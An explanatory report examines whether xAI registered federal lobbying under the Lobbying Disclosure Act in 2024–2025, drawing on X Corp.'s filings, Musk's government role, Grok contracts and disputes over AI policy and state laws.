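# xAI and registered federal lobbying on AI policy, 2024–2025

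## What the law requires and whether xAI registered

xAI is the American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that makes the chatbot Grok. Companies that lobby the US federal government above certain thresholds must disclose it under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995, and anyone can read their filings online. No known registration under that law names xAI, either as the registrant (the company or lobbying firm that files) or as the client (the organisation for which the lobbyists work).

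The evidence on registrants is much better than the evidence on clients. *Search Registrant Information*, an index from the Office of the Clerk of the U.S. House of Representatives, listed six registrants under the letter X on 2 May 2026. One was X Corp., the company that runs the social network X and that xAI bought in March 2025. None was xAI or X.AI. The only direct statement about clients is in Ithildin's *xAI*, a page on an anonymous website, which reports that the Senate's lobbying database holds no registration for xAI or X.AI. The law does not require registration for a good deal of contact with government, which limits what either absence shows.

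### Who has to register

The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate receive the filings and publish their joint interpretation of the rules in *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The guidance does not have the force of law, but it is the best account of how the two offices apply the Act. The US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia enforces the Act.

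The registration test applies first to individuals rather than to the company. A lobbyist is someone who is paid to work for a client, makes more than one lobbying contact for that client, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is a communication to a covered official, on the client's behalf, about legislation, rules, policy, programmes or contracts. Lobbying activities include both these contacts and the research, planning and drafting behind them.

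In Congress, "covered officials" include members and their staff, and committee and leadership staff. In the executive branch, they include the president and vice president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, the top five pay levels of political appointees, military officers from one-star rank up, and lower-ranking political appointees known as Schedule C. Members of the Senior Executive Service, the corps of senior managers in the agencies, are not covered unless they also belong to one of those groups. A company can therefore talk at length with some of the people who run federal technology programmes without making a lobbying contact.

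The same person must meet both parts of the personal test. The Office of the Clerk's guidance gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One spends 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying and speaks to officials, while the other spends 25 percent of his and speaks to none. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register for that client, however much it earns from the work. In another example, the chief executive of a defence contractor flies to Washington to discuss renewing a contract. He is not a lobbyist because he spends too little of his time lobbying. His company must count the cost of the trip only because it is already registered for other reasons.

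Registration also depends on how much money is involved. In 2024, a company with its own lobbyists was exempt if it spent no more than $14,000 on lobbying in a quarter. The limit rose to $16,000 on 1 January 2025. For a lobbying firm, the limit applies to its income from each client, and it rose from $3,000 to $3,500 a quarter. This was the first increase for firms since 2013, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's registration thresholds increase for lobbyist employers and lobbying firms* (2025). The statute gives lower figures because it sets base amounts that are adjusted for inflation every four years. Congress.wiki's *Registration*, an unofficial copy of the relevant part, lists $2,500 for firms.

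Inside Political Law calls the money thresholds low and the bar for counting as a lobbyist relatively high. That is fair for a company with a substantial Washington operation, but the money test can matter for a company whose operation is very small. An employee who earns $200,000 a year and spends exactly a fifth of her time lobbying would cost her employer $10,000 a quarter in salary, well under the threshold. The company must also count overheads, the time of colleagues who help her, and anything it pays to outside firms. In one of the official examples, $10,000 in staff costs and $7,000 in fees to an outside firm put a trade association over the threshold.

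Once an employer or firm meets the tests, it has 45 days to register. The 45 days start when it engages someone to make more than one lobbying contact, or when that person makes a second one, whichever comes first. In an example from the Office of the Clerk's guidance, an employee contacts her congressman in June, expecting to leave it there, and is told in August to follow up. Her company's duty to register dates from August.

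xAI could have had people in Washington meeting officials in 2024 and 2025 without having to register. It would have had to register once one employee met the legal definition of a lobbyist and its total lobbying spending passed the quarterly limit. If it relied wholly on outside firms, each firm would have had to register separately with xAI as its client, and xAI itself would not have been a registrant.

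### What the forms contain

The registration, form LD-1, lists the registrant, the client, the lobbyists and the issues on which they expect to work. It also lists any covered government post each lobbyist held in the previous 20 years, and any affiliated organisations. An affiliated organisation is one other than the client that contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter to the lobbying and actively helps to plan, supervise or control it. Choosing the lobbyists or setting legislative priorities counts as active participation, but paying dues or receiving reports does not.

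Registrants then file a quarterly report, form LD-2, due 20 days after the quarter ends, or on the next business day if that day is not a business day. *Notices and Announcements*, from the Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives, lists 21 April as the due date for the first quarter of 2025. A lobbying firm reports its income from the client, and a company with its own lobbyists reports its total lobbying expenses, including what it pays outside firms. Both figures are good-faith estimates to the nearest $10,000, and amounts under $5,000 need only a tick in a box. For each general issue area, the report also lists the specific issues, the lobbyists who worked on them, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted.

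The rule on specific issues matters most for tracing a company's interest in AI policy. Under the Office of the Clerk's guidance, a bill number alone is not enough, since a long bill may contain hundreds of unrelated provisions. The entry should tell the public, "standing alone", what interested the client. A registrant must file every quarter, even with nothing to report, until it formally terminates its registration.

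The Lobbying Disclosure Act relies on self-reporting. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate check filings and ask for corrections, but they cannot enforce the Act. A knowing failure to comply can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000, and a knowing and corrupt failure can bring up to five years in prison. Nothing in the public record suggests that xAI broke these rules, and a missing registration is not in itself evidence of a violation.

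### One group, several companies

Lobbying law applies to legal entities, and xAI's corporate structure has changed since Musk founded the company in March 2023. In February 2025 its formal name was still x.AI Corp., the name Blumenthal (2025) used in *Letter from Blumenthal to xAI*, which he addressed to the company's general counsel on behalf of a Senate subcommittee looking into Musk's role in government. In March 2025 xAI and X combined, and X Corp. became part of xAI's group. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. Sacra's *xAI*, a profile on an investor-research site, gives the same sequence.

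The company's later names fall outside 2024 and 2025, but they matter to anyone searching the registers today. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reported that SpaceX described xAI as a subsidiary when it filed to sell shares to the public in May 2026. By late October, the company behind Grok was contracting with business customers as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, according to SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026).

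AIQ Phase LLC also belongs on the list. On 14 July 2025 xAI announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) noted awards the same day to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The Pentagon's notice, which the contract-tracking site HigherGov reproduces, records a $200 million agreement that month between the same office and AIQ Phase for prototypes of "frontier AI capabilities", but does not mention xAI. Ithildin found AIQ Phase in a government contractor register at a Palo Alto address that it identifies as an xAI office, though the Pentagon notice places the company in San Francisco. AIQ Phase is very likely xAI's contracting company, because the sum, month and awarding office all match, but neither xAI nor the Pentagon has confirmed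 this in these documents.

The contract alone would not have required anyone to register. Under the Office of the Clerk's guidance, communications that an existing federal contract requires, such as technical reports to the agency, are not lobbying contacts. A communication to a covered official that seeks a new contract or a change in policy is a lobbying contact.

Each legal entity assesses separately whether it must register, so a parent company counts only its own activities, not its subsidiary's. In an example from the guidance, a lobbyist works for Company A, a wholly owned subsidiary of Company B, and advances the interests of both. Company A registers and files the reports because it is the employer. Its registration lists Company B as an affiliated organisation if Company B contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter and takes an active part in directing the lobbying. The contribution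 can be indirect. Capital that the parent previously put into the subsidiary probably counts if the subsidiary now uses it to pay the lobbyist's salary.

As an exception, a parent company may file a single registration for several subsidiaries if it closely controls them and the lobbyists divide their time among them. The registration must name the subsidiaries as affiliates and make clear that the lobbyists are the subsidiaries' employees.

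Under these rules, the March 2025 purchase did not make xAI a registrant. X Corp. could keep filing under its existing registration, even if its lobbyists began to represent xAI's interests too. xAI would have had to register if those lobbyists had moved onto its own payroll or if it had hired others. xAI's name could also appear in the field for affiliated organisations on X Corp.'s filings, where a search by registrant or client would miss it.

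### What the searches can and cannot show

The House index is good evidence that no company named xAI or X.AI was on its list of registrants on 2 May 2026. By then every deadline for 2025 had passed. A company that became required to register on 31 December 2025 would have had to file by mid-February 2026, and then submit a quarterly report in April. If xAI had built its own team of registered lobbyists by the end of 2025 and kept it, its name should have been on the list.

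The index is weaker evidence about registrations that have since ended. It lists only six names under X, which is few for a law three decades old and suggests that the page leaves out registrants that have terminated. A company that registered in 2024 and closed its registration a year later, or when SpaceX took over in February 2026, might not appear. The X page also doesn't cover companies whose names begin with other letters, such as AIQ Phase.

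The larger gap is that the index lists filers rather than their clients, so an outside firm lobbying for xAI would appear under the firm's own name. Hiring outside firms was common in the period. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) described AI companies taking on more of them while also enlarging their own policy staffs in Washington. Musk's group uses outside lobbyists too, at least now. According to Business Today's *Elon Musk hires Democratic lobbyists as SpaceX braces for Washington scrutiny* (2026), SpaceX hired five lobbyists with Democratic links as Congress prepared to scrutinise his businesses, though this was in November 2026, after the period covered here.

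Ithildin's claim about the Senate database is relevant to this gap because the database can be searched by client as well as by registrant. But the page gives neither the type of search behind the claim nor its date. The page is also unreliable on a basic fact. It identifies a former president of Stanford University as xAI's chief executive, based on an entry in campaign-finance records, whereas Blumenthal's letter correctly names Musk. Its claim about the Senate database fits the rest of the evidence but is only a lead.

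*Elon Musk*, a profile by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, supports the same conclusion. It gives 2025 federal lobbying totals for X and for Tesla, Musk's car company, but none for xAI. The profile would probably have included any sizeable contract between xAI and a lobbying firm, though a small one could have gone unnoticed.

| Name | As registrant | As client of an outside firm |
|---|---|---|
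| xAI, X.AI Corp. | Absent from the House index under X on 2 May 2026 | No Senate registration, according to Ithildin; search date unknown |
| X.AI LLC, X.AI Holdings | Absent from the House index under X on 2 May 2026 | Perhaps within Ithildin's search for "X.AI"; unconfirmed |
| AIQ Phase LLC | Open: the index page for X does not cover it | Open |

Searching the Senate database's client field for each of these names would fill most of the gaps, and OpenSecrets, a non-profit that republishes the filings by client, offers a second way to check. Until someone documents such a search, the conclusion is that xAI almost certainly had no registration of its own in force in May 2026 and probably had no registered outside lobbyists in 2024 or 2025, though the second judgement is much less certain.

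### The fights that a filing might have named

Three federal disputes in 2025 directly concerned companies like xAI, and a quarterly report on AI lobbying from that year would likely mention at least one of them.

The earliest dispute was over federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill, H.R. 1, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, and an attempt to revive the idea in the annual defence bill failed later that year. The rule on specific issues exists for cases like this. The public could not learn from a report listing only "H.R. 1" whether the lobbying concerned AI, because the bill also dealt with taxes, health care and much else.

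President Trump then took up the same cause in a December 2025 executive order. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it found too burdensome. States with those laws risked losing some federal broadband money. *Generative Influence* (2026), a report by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the policy, describes the order as an attempt to bar states from regulating AI, though an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Anyone who pressed White House staff over the order's wording was making lobbying contacts, because everyone in the Executive Office of the President is a covered official.

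xAI had plenty riding on both. SpaceX's share filing of May 2026 named California's and New York's laws on advanced AI among the regulatory risks to its subsidiary, as MLex reported.

The remaining dispute was over export controls, the federal limits on selling goods or technology abroad, particularly sales of advanced AI chips to China. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip makers offer their most powerful products to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under arms restrictions. The Senate included it in its version of the defence bill in October 2025, but the final text in December left it out. Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, would have required a way to check where exported chips end up. xAI trains Grok on very large numbers of Nvidia chips, so it was among the American buyers that the GAIN AI Act would have given priority.

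## What X Corp.'s lobbying reports show

X Corp. reported lobbying on artificial intelligence both before and after xAI bought it in March 2025, but mostly in terms too broad to show what it wanted. In 2024 it named four AI bills, two of them about faked or AI-made election material. In 2025 the only AI-related measure it is known to have named is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law on intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones. None of the known entries for either year mentions export controls, federal preemption or data centres, though X Corp.'s report for the first quarter of 2026 lists a chip export bill and data centres.

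This section draws on four of X Corp.'s eight in-house reports for 2024 and 2025, plus one report from an outside firm. The four in-house reports that still need checking include those for the second and fourth quarters of 2025, when the fights over preemption were most intense. An entry on preemption in either would considerably change the findings here.

### One firm's report in detail

TwinLogic Strategies (2025), a Washington lobbying firm, reported $40,000 in income from X Corp. for the first quarter of 2025. The firm's registration for this client dates from May 2020, when the company was still called Twitter.

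TwinLogic divided the work into four issue areas. Under consumer issues it listed nine subjects, and "issues related to artificial intelligence" came eighth. The others were content moderation, the legal liability of internet platforms, reform of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (the 1986 law on government access to private messages), commercial data security, consumer privacy, misinformation, children's privacy and child sexual exploitation. TwinLogic did not mention AI under the other three areas, which covered government matters (such as election interference and surveillance), online copyright, and digital trade.

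TwinLogic named four lobbyists under consumer issues, three of whom had worked in Congress. Elizabeth Frazee had been legislative director to Representative Bob Goodlatte and press secretary to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Greg Barnes had been counsel to the House Judiciary Committee, and Matthew Plaster had worked for the Senate Commerce Committee. The firm listed contacts with the House, the Senate, the State Department and the White House for the same area.

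The form indicates that TwinLogic lobbied for X Corp. on AI, among other subjects, in those three months. It does not establish that four lobbyists spoke to the White House about AI, because it lists lobbyists and government bodies for a whole issue area, not for each subject within it. For example, only one lobbyist might have worked on AI and spoken only to Senate staff, while the White House contacts concerned content moderation.

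The report also lists no AI bill and includes no position, so lobbying for a rule would look the same as lobbying against it. It is impossible to tell how much of the $40,000 went to AI, because the sum covers all four areas and the firm did not have to break it down.

The first six subjects in TwinLogic's list match, in the same order, those in X Corp.'s *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the fourth quarter of 2024. Twitter was using all six phrases by the end of 2021, according to ProPublica, a news organisation that republishes lobbying filings. The company and its outside firm seem to reuse the same list from one quarter to the next. The inclusion of AI is therefore good evidence of a continuing interest, but weak evidence of how much AI lobbying took place in a given quarter.

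### Spending, and how to avoid counting it twice

*Big Tech Lobbies for a Seat at the Table* (Minkin, 2025) puts X Corp.'s lobbying expenses for the quarter at $170,000. That total should already include TwinLogic's $40,000, because a company's reported expenses cover its outside firms' fees, so adding the two figures would count the $40,000 twice. The other $130,000 or so would cover X Corp.'s own staff, its overheads and any other firms it hired.

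If TwinLogic earned $40,000 in every quarter of 2025, adding its income to X Corp.'s $720,000 for the year would inflate the total by 22 percent.

Minkin was writing for Issue One, an advocacy group that campaigns for tighter regulation of large technology companies and adds up the lobbying spending they report each quarter. Most of X Corp.'s quarterly spending can be worked out from the group's running totals. Issue One's *As Congress Debates Bipartisan Social Media Safeguards, Tech Giants Dig In* (2024) gave $170,000 for the first quarter of 2024, down 45 percent from a year earlier. Its *As KOSA Prepares for the Senate Floor* (2024) put the total at $370,000 by the end of June, and its *Big Tech Ramps Up Lobbying as Industry Seeks to Thwart Legislation* (2024) put it at $560,000 by the end of September. Minkin's *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration* (2025) gave $720,000 for the whole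 year, about 15 percent less than in 2023.

X Corp. spent $340,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to Minkin (2025), *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, which misprints the year as 2024. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* reports $720,000 for all of 2025, the same as in 2024. That leaves $380,000 for the second half of 2025, with no breakdown by quarter.

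The Revolving Door Project also gives $720,000 for 2025. Both groups are reporting the same disclosures, so their agreement mainly rules out a copying error. The project's figure of $190,000 for the first quarter of 2026 is plausible because Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives the same amount for the following quarter. The expense line on X Corp.'s first-quarter filing would show whether the figure is correct.

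The official totals are approximate, even apart from rounding. Companies can choose on the form to use tax law's definitions of lobbying instead of the Lobbying Disclosure Act's. ProPublica warns that some organisations also include spending that does not belong in a federal report, such as money spent lobbying state governments.

### The eight quarters side by side

The table's totals for the last three quarters of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025 are differences between Issue One's running totals. "Unchecked" marks a filing, or possible filing, not yet looked up in the Senate database.

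| Quarter | X Corp.'s total expenses | AI entries in X Corp.'s own report | Outside firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | $170,000 | Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 2770); S. 1993, on generative AI and section 230; no general AI entry | Unchecked |
| Q2 2024 | $200,000 | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Q3 2024 | $190,000 | "Issues related to artificial intelligence"; S. 2770; S. 1993; AI Transparency in Elections Act (S. 3875); Future of Artificial Intelligence Act (S. 4178); two deepfake bills, the TAKE IT DOWN and DEFIANCE Acts | Unchecked |
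| Q4 2024 | $160,000 | As in Q3 2024, but without the DEFIANCE Act | Unchecked |
| Q1 2025 | $170,000 | Unchecked | TwinLogic, $40,000: "Issues related to artificial intelligence"; other firms unchecked |
| Q2 2025 | $170,000 | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Q3 2025 | $380,000 for Q3 and Q4 together | "Issues related to artificial intelligence, generally"; TAKE IT DOWN Act | Unchecked |
| Q4 2025 | Included in the Q3 figure | Unchecked | Unchecked |

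The phrase "issues related to artificial intelligence" first appeared in X Corp.'s own reports in either the second or the third quarter of 2024. It is much less detailed than the official guidance calls for, and the bills listed in the reports are more informative.

Two of the bills dealt with elections. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned materially deceptive AI-made images, audio and video of candidates for federal office. The AI Transparency in Elections Act would have required disclaimers on political advertisements made with AI. Wifredo Fernández, who signs X Corp.'s reports, was its head of government affairs for the United States and Canada in June 2024, when he wrote to Senator Mark Warner about X's role in the coming elections. The letter had a separate heading for AI (Fernández, 2024).

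S. 1993 was more relevant to xAI's business. Section 230 of the Communications Act largely protects online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, and the bill would have removed that protection for claims involving generative AI. X Corp. first listed the bill for the last quarter of 2023, according to the filings that ProPublica republishes. xAI released Grok to some X subscribers in the same quarter. The timing may be a coincidence, since X hosts much AI-made material from other sources and so would have had reason to follow the bill even without Grok.

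X Corp.'s *Lobbying Report* (2024) for the third quarter added the Future of Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have given the federal government's AI Safety Institute a basis in law and had it work on voluntary standards and tests for AI systems. Of the four bills, it relates most to building AI models and least to running a social network. X Corp. and xAI were then still separate companies, though Musk controlled both, and the filing does not show whose interests the lobbying served.

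The deepfake bills concern AI but belong in a separate group, because X Corp., as a host of user content, would have had a stake in them even if it had no connection to an AI developer. The TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent and required platforms to remove them quickly after a complaint. The DEFIANCE Act would have let victims of sexual deepfakes sue.

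### What changed after xAI bought X

X Corp. reported spending $170,000 on lobbying in both the quarter before xAI bought it and the quarter after. Its second-half total was only $40,000 higher than its first-half total. The reports don't show the sudden increase one might expect if xAI had used its new subsidiary to build a large lobbying operation.

The wording on AI became less specific. X Corp.'s *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the third quarter of 2025 names none of the four AI bills from 2024. The change of ownership may not be the reason, since all four bills expired with the outgoing Congress in January 2025. Still, X Corp. again listed the Kids Online Safety Act and other children's safety measures under their new bill numbers, but no general AI bill. The report also still lists the TAKE IT DOWN Act, under trade, although it had become law in May. Lobbying on a law after it passes usually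 concerns how the government will apply it.

X Corp. also reported contacts with more of the government in 2025. Its 2024 reports list only the House and Senate, though the second-quarter report was not checked. Its report for the third quarter of 2025 adds the State Department, the Federal Communications Commission, the Federal Trade Commission and the Executive Office of the President. But TwinLogic had already reported contacts with the State Department and White House for the first quarter of 2025, which ended within days of the purchase. The change of administration in January and X Corp.'s lobbying by the third quarter on foreign governments' content rules, including the European Union's Digital Services Act, explain the wider list better than xAI's ownership does.

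X Corp.'s in-house team stayed small. Its named lobbyists were Fernández and Collin Husted in the third quarter of 2024, and only Fernández in the fourth. A year later, they were Fernández and Deanna Khananisho. It is unknown whether X Corp. changed its outside firms after the purchase, because the only known report from one of those firms covers the first quarter of 2025.

The clearest shift came a year after the purchase. X Corp.'s *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026 lists the AI OVERWATCH Act, a House bill that would give Congress a say over sales of advanced AI chips to China and other rival countries. It also adds energy as an issue area, with one entry on "energy and data center infrastructure" and one body contacted, the Department of Energy. It is also the first of these reports to name the Commerce Department, which administers chip export controls, although X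 Corp. listed the department under trade and the chip bill under consumer issues.

These concerns are much more typical of a company that trains large AI models than of a social network. By early 2026, X Corp.'s lobbyists were probably representing xAI's interests as well as their employer's. The shift may have started in the fourth quarter of 2025, which was not checked. It coincided with SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026, so it is hard to say which change of ownership mattered more.

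None of the issue entries in these X Corp. and TwinLogic filings mentions xAI or Grok. TwinLogic's report also lists no affiliated organisation, but the purchase took place near the end of the period the report covers. X Corp.'s registration and any later updates to it are a better place to look for xAI's name, because companies list only the affiliates they are adding or removing on the quarterly form.

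The Revolving Door Project's profile of Musk says X's AI lobbying concerns consumer product safety, digital trade and data centre infrastructure. Consumer product safety is essentially the name of the official category under which X Corp. files its general entry on AI. Digital trade matches the trade category, where the only AI-related item is the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The data centre entry comes from the 2026 report and does not appear in the known filings for 2025. There is no evidence so far that X spent any of its $720,000 in 2025 lobbying on data centres, although the profile alone could easily give that impression.

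### Tesla and SpaceX

Tesla spent more than twice as much as X on federal lobbying in 2025. The Revolving Door Project puts Tesla's spending at $1.57 million for the year and $760,000 for the first quarter of 2026. The project reports that Tesla lobbied Congress, the White House and federal agencies on AI, and ties this lobbying to the company's autonomous vehicle technology. Tesla's spending should not count towards xAI's, because Tesla is a separate public company outside the group that owns xAI, and safety rules for self-driving cars have little bearing on a chatbot developer. Tesla's filings would show whether it also lobbied on broader questions, such as state AI laws or the supply of chips.

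SpaceX's filings matter more for 2026 than for the period covered here. SpaceX has had registered lobbyists for many years, mainly for its space business. If xAI's policy work moved to SpaceX after SpaceX bought it in February 2026, SpaceX's quarterly reports would probably mention Grok, AI policy or xAI itself, but it is not yet known whether they do. The Revolving Door Project's profile gives no lobbying figures for SpaceX, probably because it lists only Musk's positions at Tesla, xAI and X Corp., so the omission is not evidence either way.

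## What the lobbying reports do not capture

Federal lobbying reports need not include most of what is publicly known about xAI's policy views and its access to government. The Lobbying Disclosure Act does not cover public statements, lawsuits, lobbying of state governments, or Musk's official acts while he held a government job. Private appeals to senior federal officials about policy or contracts are covered, but a report would reflect them only if the company behind them was registered.

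Musk's access to President Trump is well documented. The clearest sign that it may have helped xAI is that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body he led in early 2025, told officials at one federal department to use Grok. Federal agencies outside the Pentagon reported very little use of Grok in 2025, and there is no evidence that Musk or xAI broke lobbying law.

### Positions on AI legislation

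Musk and xAI have taken public positions on state AI laws, but neither is known to have taken one on the federal disputes of 2025.

Musk's best-known position is his support for SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. In August 2024 he wrote on X that the state "should probably pass" it, and that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. California's governor later vetoed the bill. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had opposed it, according to a July 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI.

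Musk's post was not reportable because the Act covers only federal policy. The Act's list of terms, reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, also exempts anything published or broadcast to the public.

Musk gave his personal view of SB 1047 in a post. The Future of Life Institute listed the post as xAI's position on the bill, but found no public information about the company's stance on federal preemption.

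xAI's own words came later. It sued Colorado over the state's AI law in April 2026 and said that a patchwork of state rules could "hamper innovation and deter competition in an open market", as Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over State’s New AI Law* (2026) reported. Supporters of preemption make the same argument, so xAI may well have favoured it by then. Its view in 2025, when Congress was debating the question, is still unknown. No statement by xAI on export controls or on a named federal AI bill is known from 2024 or 2025 either.

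xAI had a chance to set out its views in early 2025, when the White House asked for public comments on its planned AI Action Plan. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) examines 45 of them closely, none from xAI. The only specialist AI developers in that sample were Anthropic and OpenAI, so xAI's absence is weak evidence that it did not respond. The paper does report that Tesla submitted nothing. Searching the published responses for xAI's name would settle whether it commented. A comment would not have counted as a lobbying contact, because the Act exempts replies to a Federal Register notice that go to the official named in it.

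Musk's personal views are a poor guide to xAI's positions. In September 2026, he joined Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI in asking the industry to slow down, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five months earlier, xAI had gone to court to stop a state from regulating AI.

### Musk's job in government

Musk led DOGE as a special government employee, a temporary status that allows people to keep outside jobs, and left in May 2025. The Lobbying Disclosure Act treats all federal employees as public officials, and it does not count their communications in an official capacity as lobbying contacts. If Musk advised Trump, as part of his DOGE work, to use more AI in government, the Act did not require anyone to report it, even though xAI sells AI.

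The exemption would not have applied if Musk had asked the president, on xAI's behalf, for a contract or a change in policy. Even then, xAI would have had to register only if Musk or another employee met the full legal definition of a lobbyist. Musk was dividing his time between the government and several companies, so a fairly small number of hours of lobbying might have put him over the definition's threshold of 20 percent of his time for xAI. Outsiders can't check this because no public record shows how he spent his time.

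Musk was probably a covered official, since DOGE was part of the Executive Office of the President. Under a literal reading of the Act, an xAI employee who pressed him on federal AI policy for the company's benefit would have been making a lobbying contact with their own chief executive. There is no evidence that anyone did so.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, wrote to xAI about these overlapping roles on 5 February 2025. He was concerned that Musk's position could give xAI an advantage over competitors and improper influence over the agencies that oversee it. Robert Keele, then xAI's general counsel, replied that the company had no reason to think it was breaking any law that applied to its business. He wrote that laws on people serving in the executive branch were "outside our ken". Blumenthal called the reply "blatantly,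 brazenly unresponsive and inadequate". Blumenthal also cited reports that DOGE planned to dismiss as many as 500 people at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including most of the staff of the government's AI Safety Institute.

Keele's letter did not have to be reported, because the Act exempts written answers to a covered official's request for specific information. But according to guidance from the Office of the Clerk of the U.S. House of Representatives, an exempt communication still counts as lobbying activity if it supports a later lobbying contact, and the time spent on it then counts towards the 20 percent test.

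An April 2026 letter gives a better idea of who represents xAI in Washington. In it, Fernández (2026) wrote to Senator Charles Grassley on behalf of X.AI LLC about the company's reports of online child exploitation. X Corp.'s 2025 lobbying reports had listed Fernández as a lobbyist, and he signed the letter with the same title he had used in X Corp.'s reply to Blumenthal. The two companies therefore shared a head of government affairs by April 2026 at the latest. In February 2025, Keele had described X as a separate company.

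James Burnham, DOGE's general counsel until June 2025, became xAI's general counsel that November (Bravender, 2025, *Ex-DOGE attorney joins Musk AI firm*). As a company lawyer, he would appear in lobbying filings only if he also lobbied.

### Selling Grok to federal agencies

Talks about a new federal contract count as lobbying contacts only when they involve covered officials. These include the heads of major agencies but not most career purchasing staff. The Act also exempts bids submitted in response to a published notice if they go to the official named in it.

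xAI launched "Grok for Government" in July 2025. Alongside its Pentagon contract, it announced that any federal agency could buy its products through the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for the rest of government. FedScoop's *Elon Musk’s Grok is now working with the US government* reported that GSA programmers had already discussed adding Grok to a testing tool. Conversations between xAI and those programmers would almost certainly not have been lobbying contacts. A private pitch to the head of the GSA would have been.

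xAI reached another deal with the GSA in September 2025, at 42 cents per agency. Musk said at the time that his team wanted to work with Trump to "rapidly deploy AI throughout the government", a statement that was exempt too because it was public. It is not known which officials xAI dealt with on any of these sales, so it is unclear whether the talks included reportable contacts.

DOGE's own promotion of Grok is more troubling. According to Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story*, DOGE told officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use Grok although the department had not approved it. Lobbying law largely doesn't cover this, since the communication was between government employees doing their jobs. Any objection would have to rest on conflict-of-interest rules.

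### The executive order of May 2026

The most prominent claim about Musk's personal influence on AI policy concerns an executive order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May 2026. The draft would have set up a voluntary system for companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Trump called off the signing ceremony a few hours beforehand.

Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, had persuaded the White House to drop the order. The Washington Post gave a similar account, which the Mumbai Mirror reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026). In it, three unnamed people said the technology leaders who spoke to Trump had warned him that the new system could hold back AI development.

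Musk called this false. He wrote on X that he still did not know what was in the order and that "the President only spoke to me after declining to sign", according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Meta also said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterwards.

The reports disagree about the timing. One of the Post's sources said that Trump postponed the signing after talking to Sacks and other industry leaders, then spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg that afternoon before telling his staff that the order could not go ahead. On that account, Musk's call came too late to cause the postponement but could have influenced what happened next. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) put the conversations with Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Axios' timing is hard to reconcile with Musk's denial, unless Musk spoke to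 Trump late on Thursday morning, just after the cancellation.

The evidence that Sacks influenced the reversal is much stronger than the evidence that Musk did. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes Sacks's call to the president and does not mention Musk. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* attributes the reversal to warnings from Sacks and AI companies that a 90-day review would be too burdensome. xAI had agreed on 5 May to give the government access to new models for testing before release, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), so it had accepted at least the principle of early testing.

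On 2 June Trump issued a version of the AI executive order that asks for up to 30 days' access (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The shorter period suits AI developers, but it does not show which of them secured it.

If Musk did urge Trump to drop or weaken the order on behalf of his companies, the call was a lobbying contact. This would be true even if Trump placed the call, because the exemption for answering an official's questions covers only written replies. But one call does not make someone a lobbyist. SpaceX owned xAI by then and had registered lobbyists of its own, so it would have had to include the cost of any lobbying Musk did for it in its quarterly total, where the public would see only a slightly larger number. If Musk was giving Trump his personal opinion, there was nothing to report.

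### Lawsuits and state lobbying

xAI has challenged state AI laws directly in court. MLex's *xAI seeks injunction against California AI data disclosure law* reported that the company had asked a federal judge to block a law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. In the Colorado case, xAI argued that the state's law violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The law aims to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions such as hiring. xAI said it would force the company to make Grok reflect the state's views on diversity and discrimination.

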